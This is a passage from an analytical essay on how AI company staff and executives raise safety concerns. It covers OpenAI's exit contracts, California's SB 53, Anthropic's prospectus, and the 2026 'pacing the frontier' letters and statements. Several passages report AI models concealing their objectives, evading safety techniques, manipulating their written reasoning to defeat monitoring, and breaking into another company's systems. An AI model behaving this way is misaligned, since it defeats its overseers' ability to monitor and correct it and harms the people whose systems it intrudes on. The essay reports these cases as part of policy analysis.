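NASA was receiving about 100,000 reports a year by the late 2010s, but it is harder to show that they made flying safer. Hoffmann (2010), writing in the FAA's own magazine, quotes an official who credits the system with helping to prevent avoidable accidents, but offers no measurement. American flying has become much safer since the 1970s, although over the same period aircraft acquired ground-proximity alarms and airlines changed how they trained crews. The reports don't provide a reliable measure either, because pilots choose whether to file them. A rise in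 reports of a hazard might mean that it has become more common or that pilots trust the system more. Hoffmann notes that other countries have set up their own versions and that medicine and the railways have adapted the idea, so people who run dangerous operations evidently think it is useful.

This system would work badly for AI executives. There are so few frontier labs that a useful description of a model would often reveal which one built it, even with the names removed. The aviation waiver also covers only inadvertent violations, so it would not protect a company that chose to train a model despite its own safety team's doubts.

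### OpenAI's exit contracts

In May 2024 Kelsey Piper of Vox reported, in a passage that Willison quotes, that OpenAI asked departing staff to sign a contract barring them from criticising the company for the rest of their lives. Even admitting that the contract existed was a breach. Anyone who refused to sign, or signed and then broke it, could lose vested equity (shares they had already earned), which Piper thought was "likely worth millions of dollars".

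The secrecy clause may have done as much harm as the ban. Outsiders couldn't tell whether a former employee who said nothing was content or barred by contract from speaking, and neither could former colleagues who wondered whether anyone else shared their doubts.

In a statement reproduced in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, Sam Altman replied that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that the provision should never have been in its documents, and that he hadn't known about it. Days later Vox obtained documents that, according to Gizmodo, threatened former employees' equity and were signed by Altman and other senior executives. The signatures don't prove that Altman had read the clause. Even if he was right that the company never enforced it, the threat was enough to worry people.

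OpenAI backed down within about a week of the first report. On 23 May it told former employees in writing that it would not cancel their vested units, whether or not they had signed, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). In a statement to CNBC, quoted by Quartz, the company said it would also release them from their promises not to criticise it, unless the promise was mutual. Senior people are the most likely to have negotiated a mutual promise, so some of those who knew most may have remained bound.

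In July, whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that OpenAI's employment contracts were silencing staff, according to Whistleblower Network News' *OpenAI Whistleblowers File Complaint with SEC on Illegal NDAs* (2024). The SEC already forbids companies to obstruct people who want to report to it. The Republican senator Chuck Grassley released the whistleblowers' letter. Grassley (2024) also wrote to Altman, concerned that the agreements might be stopping employees from making legally protected disclosures to regulators.

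### The "Right to Warn" letter

Twelve days after OpenAI's retreat, on 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter. Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, argued that ordinary whistleblower law was not enough, because it protects people who report illegal acts and many of the risks that concerned them were not yet illegal. They asked companies to accept four principles:

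1. No company should ban criticism of its handling of risk, or punish critics by withholding money they have already earned.
2. Staff and former staff should have a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body.
3. They should also be free to raise concerns in public, provided they protect trade secrets.
4. Companies should not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed. Where no adequate anonymous route exists, people should be free to go to the public first.

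Seven of the thirteen signers gave their names. Six of the eight who had left the companies they were writing about did so, but only one of the five still employed at one did, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind. The other four worked at OpenAI. This fits the idea that fear of an employer keeps people quiet, though thirteen people who chose to sign are a small and unusual sample. Two former OpenAI employees stayed anonymous even after the company had dropped the equity threat, so they had other reasons, perhaps including the hope of working in the industry again.

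### What California's law protects

California addressed part of the letter with SB 53, a frontier AI law signed in September 2025. Its whistleblower section (full text on FindLaw) protects employees who report a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk, if they have reasonable cause to believe the danger exists. The protection applies even if the company has broken no law.

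The company may not retaliate against these employees for reporting, or use a contract to stop them. If an employee sues and shows that the report contributed to a penalty such as dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have imposed the penalty anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, update the person who made the report every month, and show the reports to officers and directors every quarter.

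Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* identifies several gaps in the law. The protection for reporting catastrophic risks covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing critical safety incidents, and it is not yet clear how broadly a court would read that description. Other employees are protected only when they report a breach of the law. A risk counts as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must also happen in one of a few ways, such as a model giving expert help with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. A cyberattack that a human directs a model to carry out doesn't count, however large. The state can fine a company $10,000 for retaliating, which is trivial for a firm with revenue above $500 million, although a successful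 lawsuit could cost far more.

The law does not cover contractors, although AI companies often hire them to test models for dangerous behaviour. An analysis by the California State Assembly lists the removal of contractors among the amendments to the bill, which Anthropic supported. The law does not cover outside directors either, so it would not protect the board members whose silence Westphal and Bednar studied.

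SB 53 also limits protection to reports made to the state attorney general, a federal authority, the employee's superiors, or colleagues with power to investigate, so it doesn't protect anyone who goes to a newspaper. The institute adds that the attorney general has no clear mandate to act if the company has broken no law, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over these risks. An employee might therefore make a protected report that nobody has the power to act on.

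It is too early to judge how well the law works. No lawsuit under the whistleblower section seems to have become public by early December 2026. According to the law firm Fisher Phillips, the state will not publish its first anonymised summary of the safety incidents companies report until 2027.

Some other laws are broader. New York's general whistleblower law covers contractors, and the institute notes that it protects reports of significant harm to even one person. The European Union's whistleblower directive covers contractors, shareholders and non-executive directors, and in some circumstances protects people who go public. The directive was due to apply to breaches of the EU's AI Act from August 2026.

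A federal law would matter most, because SB 53 covers only people with California employment contracts. Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with senators from both parties. It would cover contractors as well as employees and stop companies from using contracts to remove the protection. The bill does not appear to have become law, and Whistleblower Network News has been running a petition urging Congress to pass it.

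### What chief executives can use

Whistleblower law protects workers from their bosses. A board can dismiss a chief executive, but he mostly fears investors, customers and rivals, and labour law cannot stop shareholders from selling. SB 53 affects company leaders mainly by requiring them to see their employees' reports every quarter. That would make it hard for them to claim later that they had not known about a risk, as Charles Prince and Robert Rubin did about Citigroup's mortgage holdings.

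A chief executive can also speak to a supervisor in confidence. American banks do this routinely. Supervisors keep what they learn secret, and a bank can show them legally privileged papers without giving up the privilege against anyone else. Each company can speak separately, which avoids the antitrust risk of rivals conferring. But such talks can fail, as Prince's request to his regulators did. AI companies have a more limited channel. Under SB 53, large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services regular confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally, but the Institute for Law & AI finds that the office lacks clear power to make a company change course.

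Since 1995, a safe harbour in securities law has prevented shareholders from winning damages over a listed company's forecast if the company labelled it as a forecast and set out the main things that might make it wrong. Shareholders also lose if they cannot prove that whoever made the forecast knew it was false. The rule gives companies a reason to attach warnings to optimistic forecasts. It does much less for an executive who wants the warning to be the main point, because the share price may fall whether or not anyone can sue. It excludes initial public offerings and covers only private lawsuits, so it would not have blocked the SEC's case against Angelo Mozilo.

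### Anthropic's prospectus

A company that sells shares to the public for the first time must describe the main risks to investors in a filing. This is an unusual case in which a chief executive may face more legal risk for staying quiet than for speaking, because investors can sue the company, its directors and the executives who signed the filing if it leaves out an important fact. Investors usually don't have to prove intent to deceive.

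Anthropic announced in June 2026 that it had confidentially submitted a draft prospectus to the SEC. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026), a column published that September, asked how lawyers for Anthropic and OpenAI would describe the risk of human extinction. By then Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, had publicly put the chance that AI would kill humans within a decade above 10%. The State of AI pointed out that if the company played down the risk, a current employee would be on record contradicting the filing. Employees who speak publicly may thus make it riskier for their company to leave something out of a filing.

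In the public version of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), released on 26 October, Anthropic told investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company acknowledged this concern existed even "within our organization". Anthropic also wrote that increasingly autonomous systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention", and that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives. It doubted that any single insurer, or perhaps the whole insurance industry, could cover the harm from an AI catastrophe.

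Ortutay (2026) reports in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* that the risk section took up 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's prospectus. SpaceX, which also develops AI, had devoted 38 of more than 250 pages to risks in its prospectus. The duty to disclose risks evidently leaves companies wide discretion over how much to say. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counted 69,800 words in Anthropic's risk section and 15,600 in Meta's.

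The length of the risk disclosure is weak evidence of how worried Anthropic's leaders are. Listing a risk protects a company against lawsuits, so lawyers tend to list everything, and the SEC does not vouch for the accuracy of what they write. Anthropic's leaders had already described most of these dangers publicly. The acknowledgement of concern inside the company and the doubt about insurance are more informative because they describe Anthropic's own position, and the company could be sued if they were misleading.

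Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complained that the company mentioned existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and that it was trying to sound as normal as possible. The sentence about existential risk supports his complaint. Anthropic wrote that the danger would arise if AI systems "were misused, replicated, weaponized, or allowed to operate" with great autonomy, without saying who might allow it. Elsewhere the company treats a disaster mainly as a threat to its business, through damaged reputation, public backlash or new regulation. Disclosure rules partly call for this, since their purpose is to warn investors who might lose money.

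The duty to disclose a risk doesn't require a company to reduce it. Mills reports that Anthropic told investors in a filing that its success depended largely on developing the best models, and that the models' abilities might "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures. Mowshowitz concluded from the filing that Anthropic would accept outside evaluators on its own, but would slow down only if the rest of the industry did too.

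## The July 2026 letter from AI company employees

On 28 July 2026, three months before Anthropic published its prospectus, more than a thousand employees of competing AI companies jointly asked for a way to slow down together. Their statement appeared on the website *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), where *pacing* means deliberately slowing the development of the most capable AI models.

The signers wrote that the leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, with AI systems doing much of the work of designing their successors. They warned that AI could then advance faster than people could understand or control it. Society might need more time, but every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and nobody has a way to slow everyone at once. The signers asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance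 tools" that would allow the world to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

The signers did not ask anyone to slow down yet. In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said they wanted to be able to pause later, with a third party's support, but did not want a pause now.

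They didn't specify the tools either. According to the experts Nolan cites, the labs wanted neutral, government-backed guidance that could confirm a slowdown was real and bind every company equally. One possible technique comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that has long warned of extinction from AI. Its researchers say a model's internal calculations can be reproduced exactly if a company reports them in enough detail. An inspector could then, in principle, re-run a sample to check whether the company's chips had been doing what it declared.

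### Who signed

The website listed 1,134 signers on the day of publication. A day later, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz gave the number as 1,224 in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* (2026). *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) put it at 1,324 by 2 August. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who had signed, later gave a figure of about 1,337 in his newsletter.

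Dario Amodei and four other Anthropic co-founders signed the letter. So did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen, along with Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist of Meta's AI division, and Jasjeet Sekhon, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. These people direct the work that a slowdown would affect. Amodei's name was near the top of the list, but those of Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Mark Zuckerberg were not.

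The most detailed record of the signers is a copy of the list that the GitHub user akrolsmir saved on the first evening (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). It contains 867 named and 267 anonymous signers. The AI researcher Andrew Trask, whom Mowshowitz quotes, compared slightly later counts with the number of people who list each company as their employer on LinkedIn.

| Employer | Signers, 28 July | Anonymous share | Staff on LinkedIn | Signers as a share of staff |
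|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | about 24% | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 330 | about 17% | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google | 191 | about 36% | 10,219 | 1.9% |
| Meta | 62 | about 18% | not counted | not counted |

The other 18 signers worked elsewhere, including at Thinking Machines, Mistral, Microsoft and Amazon. Mowshowitz noticed that Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX, was missing.

About 4% of staff across the three companies Trask counted had signed. Google's figure is probably too high, because the staff number appears to cover only DeepMind, while the signers include people from other parts of Google, such as a security officer in its cloud business. The list is a poor guide to seniority below the top, because many signers gave no job title or called themselves "Member of Technical Staff", which can describe a new engineer or the head of a large team. Recruiters, salespeople and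 a lawyer also signed. Mowshowitz thought far more than 4% of the best-known people had signed.

The 4% is a minimum for the share of employees who agreed with the request, because some who agreed will have avoided public letters on principle or never seen this one. An anonymous poll would have given a better estimate, but no one would have learned from it that OpenAI's chief scientist agreed.

### How the organisers found so many signers

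Notebookcheck describes two non-profit groups, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, as the letter's organisers, while a Reuters report, reprinted in The Standard as *Tech employees call for US backed global effort to manage risks*, says only that they supported it.

The organisers gathered most of the names before publishing the letter. Bloomberg had reported that it was circulating, and the website opened with more than a thousand signers. Nobody therefore had to be the first to speak in public, and someone who would join only if several hundred others did could join at the start. In Granovetter's terms, the organisers had already met most people's thresholds.

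Anonymity made signing easier still. The list gives anonymous signers' employers but not their job titles, so readers have to trust the organisers that these 267 people exist and work where the list says. Some of the named signers gave only one name. One OpenAI employee appears as Roon, his online pseudonym, although he said that he had signed with his real name and that the organisers thought the pseudonym was cooler.

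Still, about three-quarters of the signers used their names, compared with only one of the five current employees who signed the "Right to Warn" letter in 2024. The 2024 letter accused companies of silencing their staff, whereas the 2026 letter criticised no company and revealed nothing confidential.

The wording also widened support. Mowshowitz identifies three helpful choices:

- The signers asked for preparation, so people who thought it too early to slow down could agree.
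- They wrote "pace" instead of "pause" or "stop".
- They did not spell out how bad the risk might be.

The 2023 statement had done nearly the reverse, naming extinction and proposing no remedy.

The letter's comment section held 70 comments on the first day, and some signers used it to qualify their support. Dawn Song, a vice-president of AI research at Meta, called pacing "heavy-handed" and said it might never be needed. Danny Sawyer, a Google researcher, thought pacing could do more harm than good, but wanted any attempt to be planned rather than improvised in a crisis. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous yet. Leo Gao of OpenAI, who signed the same text, wrote that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race".

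In comments reproduced by Mowshowitz, Nate Soares of MIRI said he thought the signers had conceded too much. He objected to the opening sentence, which says that AI could greatly improve the future but that this is not guaranteed. Engineers who thought a bridge might well collapse, he argued, would not begin by praising the better commutes it could bring. He also noted that "emerging risks" could mean either models that break into other companies' systems, which had just happened, or machines that replace humanity. Mowshowitz agreed that the phrase was deliberately ambiguous but defended it, arguing that a plainer text would have lost many signatures. Soares was glad that the statement existed and praised its clarity about automated research.

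### John Schulman's reason for signing

John Schulman, who co-founded OpenAI and is now chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". This is close to Chwe's account of public ceremonies. A researcher may know from friends that people at a rival lab are worried, but not know whether those people have heard the same about his own lab until a public list removes that doubt.

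Jeff Klingner, a software engineer at Google, used the same term and described what game theorists call an assurance game. He thought coordination would become possible once people at the labs, in China as well as the United States, saw that all the others also wanted to slow down.

The list created weaker common knowledge than that. Readers could see that many people at rival companies wanted the option of slowing down, but Sawyer's and Hadfield's comments show that someone could sign without wanting to use it. Readers also learned almost nothing about China. Clark described the signers as coming from "all the major Western AI labs", and most of them worked at American companies. Schulman's phrase, "the possible need", is also weaker than Klingner's hope.

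Schulman didn't suggest that employees had misjudged one another, as pluralistic ignorance would require. Another signer, Jon Wolverton of Google, already believed that most industry leaders privately put an "uncomfortably high probability" on things going terribly wrong. Most commenters argued for the request itself and did not mention their colleagues' views. The people who clearly revised their estimates were outside the companies. Mowshowitz said the letter was strong evidence of more support than he had expected. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed the 2024 letter, became more optimistic about slowing AI down, mostly because of the new letter.

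If many employees had been waiting for proof that others agreed, signatures would probably have surged after publication. The total rose by only 190, or 17%, in the next five days. A few prominent people seem to have joined late. Notebookcheck lists Shane Legg, a DeepMind co-founder, and Ilya Sutskever, who left OpenAI to found Safe Superintelligence, but neither was among the leading names on the first evening. The modest growth could also mean that the organisers had already reached most of the people willing to sign. Some employees might also have seen that about 97% of OpenAI's staff had not signed and concluded that few colleagues were worried.

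### The companies that joined in

OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. OpenAI said the world might at some point need to slow AI development and that it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. The day after publication, Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the letter's language and that he had discussed the "need" for pacing with White House officials, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Anthropic noted that it had called for similar tools in its own research the month before. Meta declined to comment and Google did not immediately respond, according to a CNN report carried by ABC11, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026).

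Signing the letter hardly broke any silence at Anthropic, where staff were repeating their employer's published position and the chief executive had also signed. Signing also carried little risk at OpenAI, which had helped with the text. It was bolder at Google, which had not endorsed the letter, although Hassabis had proposed a standards body that same month. More than a third of Google's signers withheld their names, about twice OpenAI's proportion, as one would expect if they feared their employer.

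Meta fits this pattern less well. Its chief executive attacked his rivals' warnings on the day the letter came out, yet most of the Meta signers gave their names. There were only 62 of them, though, and more nervous employees may not have signed at all. At Anthropic, about a quarter of signers stayed anonymous despite the company's endorsement, so some must have had reasons other than company disapproval, perhaps a dislike of publicity.

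A few comments were much franker than the statement or any company's endorsement. Swante Scholz of Google worried that his company was contributing to a race that made catastrophe "much more likely". Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, a manager at Anthropic, said the industry was trying to build things smarter than people without knowing how to control them, and called this "an insane and suicidal thing to do".

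The companies also had a commercial reason to want an agreed system. Nolan reports that in the two months before the letter, the Trump administration had suspended Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks and made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6, with few published rules. A company facing this might prefer predictable limits that also bound its rivals, whether or not it feared its own models.

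### Objections

Zuckerberg told the New York Times on the day of publication that his rivals' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom" and that tightly controlling AI would mean "abandoning our values", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. In Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay published the next month, he said he was puzzled that people who expected AI to take most jobs and leave humans largely irrelevant would hurry to build it. The signers answer that somebody else would build it if they stopped, which explains why they continue but doesn't show that they are right to.

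He also warned against an extreme concentration of power, which some signers feared too. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines thought many slowdown proposals would leave AI under the control of a few, and signed because he wanted better mechanisms designed before a crisis. Meta had an interest in this argument because days earlier it had backed a letter defending open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. A limit on development is hard to enforce on people who already have a powerful model. OpenAI later signed the open-weights letter too, so it supported both.

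Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, accused the company heads of bad faith, writing, "It is their company. They could just stop." If they are in a collective-action problem, a company that stopped alone would fall behind without making the world much safer. But Sinofsky has a point about smaller steps. By Altman's account, OpenAI had just paused training after its models broke into Hugging Face, so it could evidently stop briefly on its own. Mowshowitz, who welcomed the letter, thought each lab would benefit from moving more resources into safety work whatever its competitors did. Schulman wanted the labs to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

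Other critics suspected the large companies of trying to keep smaller competitors out. This charge was stronger against the licences Altman had backed in 2023. A limit on frontier AI would restrain the leaders first and give others time to catch up, unless only large firms could afford to follow the accompanying rules.

The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if American labs paced themselves. The signers had asked for an international effort for this reason. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, thought an agreement between the United States and China would be enough to start with. But the signers were appealing to an administration that had argued international rules would hold America back against China.

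One reader of Mowshowitz's blog doubted that employees had much influence over policy. The reader argued that staff letters work when employees use them to press their own company's managers, as OpenAI's employees did when they demanded Altman's return as chief executive in 2023. By contrast, the reader said, physicists who signed letters against nuclear weapons had little effect on policy, even though physicists had built the bomb. Another reader, who sometimes talks to policymakers, disagreed, saying that officials know they lack expertise and that a credible public statement gives them cover to act. Representative Ted Lieu connected the letter to a proposed bill for an AI "kill switch".

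## Four AI company heads back a slowdown, September 2026

The July letter asked for the means to slow AI development and left open whether anyone should use them. Less than seven weeks later, the heads of four of the largest AI companies endorsed slowing down on the same day. Their companies have since taken a few steps they might not otherwise have taken, but nobody outside the companies can yet show that AI development is slower as a result.

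### Insiders speak first

OpenAI published two posts on Sunday 6 September. One described how much AI was speeding up its own research. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* highlighted the post's figure that OpenAI's research staff were getting 3.1 days of work from AI agents for every day they worked themselves. In the other post, *An Alien Mind*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, who had signed the July letter, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer" (Pachocki, 2026). Alignment means getting an AI to try to do the right thing by human standards, and monitoring means checking whether it does.

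Pachocki also said that OpenAI's main way of monitoring its models, reading the reasoning they write out before they act, was becoming less reliable. He described the company's ability to rely on it as "progressively diminishing", partly because the models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing it down. OpenAI had little to gain by disclosing this, so the admission is better evidence of real concern than a general remark about extinction.

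He promised that OpenAI would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed", and hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards. But he also wrote that OpenAI was steering its research towards AI that improves itself, because it believed this was the only way to stay at the frontier. Kahn (2026) pointed out the same contrast in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*. OpenAI had released its newest model, GPT-6 Astra, three days earlier.

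On Tuesday 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and explained why on X. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes his claim that people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He added that many executives and senior researchers phrase this more soberly for the press, "but I hear the same people express fear privately". Stuart Russell had said much the same about chief executives. Coxon had worked at both Anthropic and OpenAI, so he was closer to these conversations than Russell, but neither man named anyone.

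Fortune (2026) reported that by the next day two of his former colleagues had publicly confirmed parts of what he wrote. One of them, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, wrote that "Jacob is correct here" and that "we really do earnestly believe" AI could kill people on that scale. Hubinger did not, in those words, confirm that executives hide this belief.

Coxon's exit cost him money, which makes it hard to dismiss as advertising. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that he left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested. He still held equity in OpenAI and could in theory have gained from damaging its rival, but he accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he complained that the safety work is real but inadequate. Researchers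 see the danger and carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop.

Fortune (2026) counted this as at least the fifth notable resignation or mass statement over safety at the leading labs since 2023, and named Hubinger's public support as one of the main differences. The audience was also much larger. Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune (2026). In the same week, the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, urged countries to put in place "cast-iron guarantees" on AI safety.

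### Nine hours on a Saturday

Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, gives a timeline for 12 September. At 10 a.m. in New York, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published a 3,800-word essay. About an hour later, Elon Musk of SpaceX shared it with the words "Dario is right". At 12.30 p.m., Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that "we need to pace the frontier". At 7 p.m., Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, wrote that the details needed work but the direction was correct.

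In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for his change of position. AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and in July OpenAI's test models had broken into another company's systems. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of AI agents that behaved just as badly could take over much of the internet.

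Amodei had signed the 2023 statement on extinction but not that year's call for a pause. He now explained that models had been too weak in 2023 to deceive or scheme in any serious way, so researchers would have learned little from extra time. He compared it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models do show such behaviour, and he thought that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He may have arrived at this explanation afterwards, but it is plausible. If it is true, he was not hiding a different private view when he stayed publicly silent about slowing down in 2023.

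He proposed a three-step plan that does not include stopping the training of models. The first step is the only one Anthropic promised to take regardless of what others did.

| Step | Who has to act | What had happened by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators from outside, working inside each company with access like an employee's | Each company | METR staff working at Anthropic since October; Altman promised the same at OpenAI |
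| Shared safety standards and limits on the rate of progress | Companies in democratic countries, with help from their governments | Amodei had outlined a law; Anthropic was trying out a short waiting period |
| International coordination | The United States, its allies and authoritarian governments | The White House had set up a hotline with China for reporting incidents |

The second step would do the most to slow the race between American companies, but it raises problems under competition law. Chatbot subscribers sued the four companies under that law within a week. So Amodei's essay contained one promise and two requests. His promise is a good first choice for a company that wants a conditional agreement later, because outside evaluators could check whether the others were keeping to it.

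### A cascade or a shared cause?

The four rivals spoke one after another, which looks like a threshold cascade, where each person speaks once enough others have. Amodei would have needed nobody to go first, Musk one person, Altman two, and Hassabis three. But any sequence of four statements can be described this way afterwards, so the better test is what each of them would have said if the others had kept quiet.

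In Altman's case, there is evidence from before 10 a.m. that Saturday. After the July break-in, he said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", as Axios reported at the time. His chief scientist's essay had been public for six days. On Friday 11 September he told Fortune, in an interview released the next day, that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. He also described pacing as a main topic of discussion at OpenAI "in recent weeks" in his reply to Amodei, which the blogger Manton Reece copied into a post also called *Pacing the Frontier*.

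Hassabis had said in January that he would support a pause if everyone joined, and in July he had proposed a body that could trigger a slowdown. Berkowitz wrote that Musk had pointedly stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown, and his company's staff were missing from the July letter. But Musk had signed the 2023 call for a pause, when he had only just begun to build a rival to OpenAI, so his agreement in September returned him to an earlier position.

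So none of the four was revealing a belief he had hidden. But Amodei's essay probably did change when the others spoke and what they said. Altman called embedded evaluators "a great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same, and there is no sign that he had planned to announce it that day. A company in an assurance game would also match a rival's move once it had seen it. The four could have been ready to speak because of a shared cause, and then have done so within nine hours because of a cascade.

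The July break-in is the strongest candidate for that shared cause, since Amodei gives it as one of his two reasons and Altman says it made OpenAI pause its training. Pachocki mentions it only briefly, to illustrate the limits of one way of training models to behave well. The incident was nearly two months old by then, but METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, had published its investigation on 26 August. Another candidate is the faster progress of AI research, which all the labs could see at the same time and which both Amodei and Pachocki wrote about.

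Public alarm didn't start the discussions at OpenAI, because Altman's "recent weeks" began before Coxon's resignation. But it may well have affected when company heads spoke publicly, since that week would have been a good time for one who already planned to.

Berkowitz wrote 51 days before the congressional elections. Legislators were begging the Speaker to keep the House in session and act on AI, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to make the most advanced AI illegal. Berkowitz suggested that putting safety ahead of growth might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on someone else's terms. Four weeks after the election, Amodei published a longer and more demanding set of proposals, which suggests that pre-election pressure may not fully explain the companies' interest, although there was also a new Congress to influence by then.

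Share sales could have pushed the two largest companies in opposite directions. OpenAI postponed its sale, which is expensive and fits Altman's stated reason, although a company may have commercial reasons for a delay that it would rather not give. Anthropic went ahead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race at the time and preparing to tell investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. The leader loses least if everybody slows down together, because it keeps its lead. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, suggested that spending billions on a race to build the biggest model may not be the best sales pitch. These motives would make a slowdown more attractive to Anthropic's managers, but they don't show that the managers invented the danger, and Hubinger and Coxon, who had no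 company to sell, described the same fear.

### Sacks's challenge

Late that Saturday David Sacks, who had been President Trump's adviser on AI, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, it would prove that the whole thing was a bid for regulatory capture or "an election-season psyop". Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reported that Sacks wanted to rely on product liability, so that AI companies would pay for harm their products did instead of seeking approval first. She noted that the European Union had already chosen strict liability, under rules due to apply from 9 December.

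The companies usually answer that stopping alone achieves nothing. Downes (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a short commentary on the essay of that name, reports that one lab, apparently Anthropic, had said a pause by a single company "would change who the front-runner is" without bringing about the wider public deliberation that is missing. Downes also doubts that Amodei's measures address the danger he describes. The companies' argument holds against a complete stop but is much weaker against smaller steps, which a company can take without giving up its place. By December Anthropic had taken several such steps, which can be compared with what Sacks asked for.

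The outside evaluators came first. On 15 October Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun work with employee-like access and that METR would publish its results. Anthropic also said evaluators should hold no equity in the companies they evaluate, and that it had signed a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with outside evaluators or auditors. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six people from METR were working in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, and that Anthropic could still require them to leave out certain sensitive findings.

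METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic exercised its right to remove most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. That worry is reasonable for anyone who wants the race to slow down, but the removal means that readers have to take the central finding largely on trust.

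The arrangement produced a public disagreement. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that its July models carried little risk of catastrophe, but called it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. Five days later Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for progress accelerated by AI, basing this on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. METR had already been reviewing Anthropic's risk reports for a year before the essay, so some of this scrutiny would probably have happened anyway, though the deeper access was new.

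Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objected that bank supervisors matter because a government can punish a bank that ignores them, whereas METR can only publish. Citigroup's supervisors had that power behind them in 2007 and did not use it, which suggests that the power to punish is not always enough. But METR has less power than they did, and the company it examines decides how much of the evidence to release.

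### Delays and releases

Gibson (2026), in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*, wrote on 14 September that Altman had told staff OpenAI was considering slowing down, and that the company had delayed the launch of Astra the week before to strengthen its safeguards. The first claim is consistent with Altman's other statements, but the second conflicts with the fact that GPT-6 Astra had been on sale since 3 September. Gibson may have meant an earlier postponement or another version, but the reported delay is too uncertain to count as a slowdown. The firmest evidence of a slowdown at OpenAI is the pause in training that Altman described in July, which came before the speeches and followed an accident.

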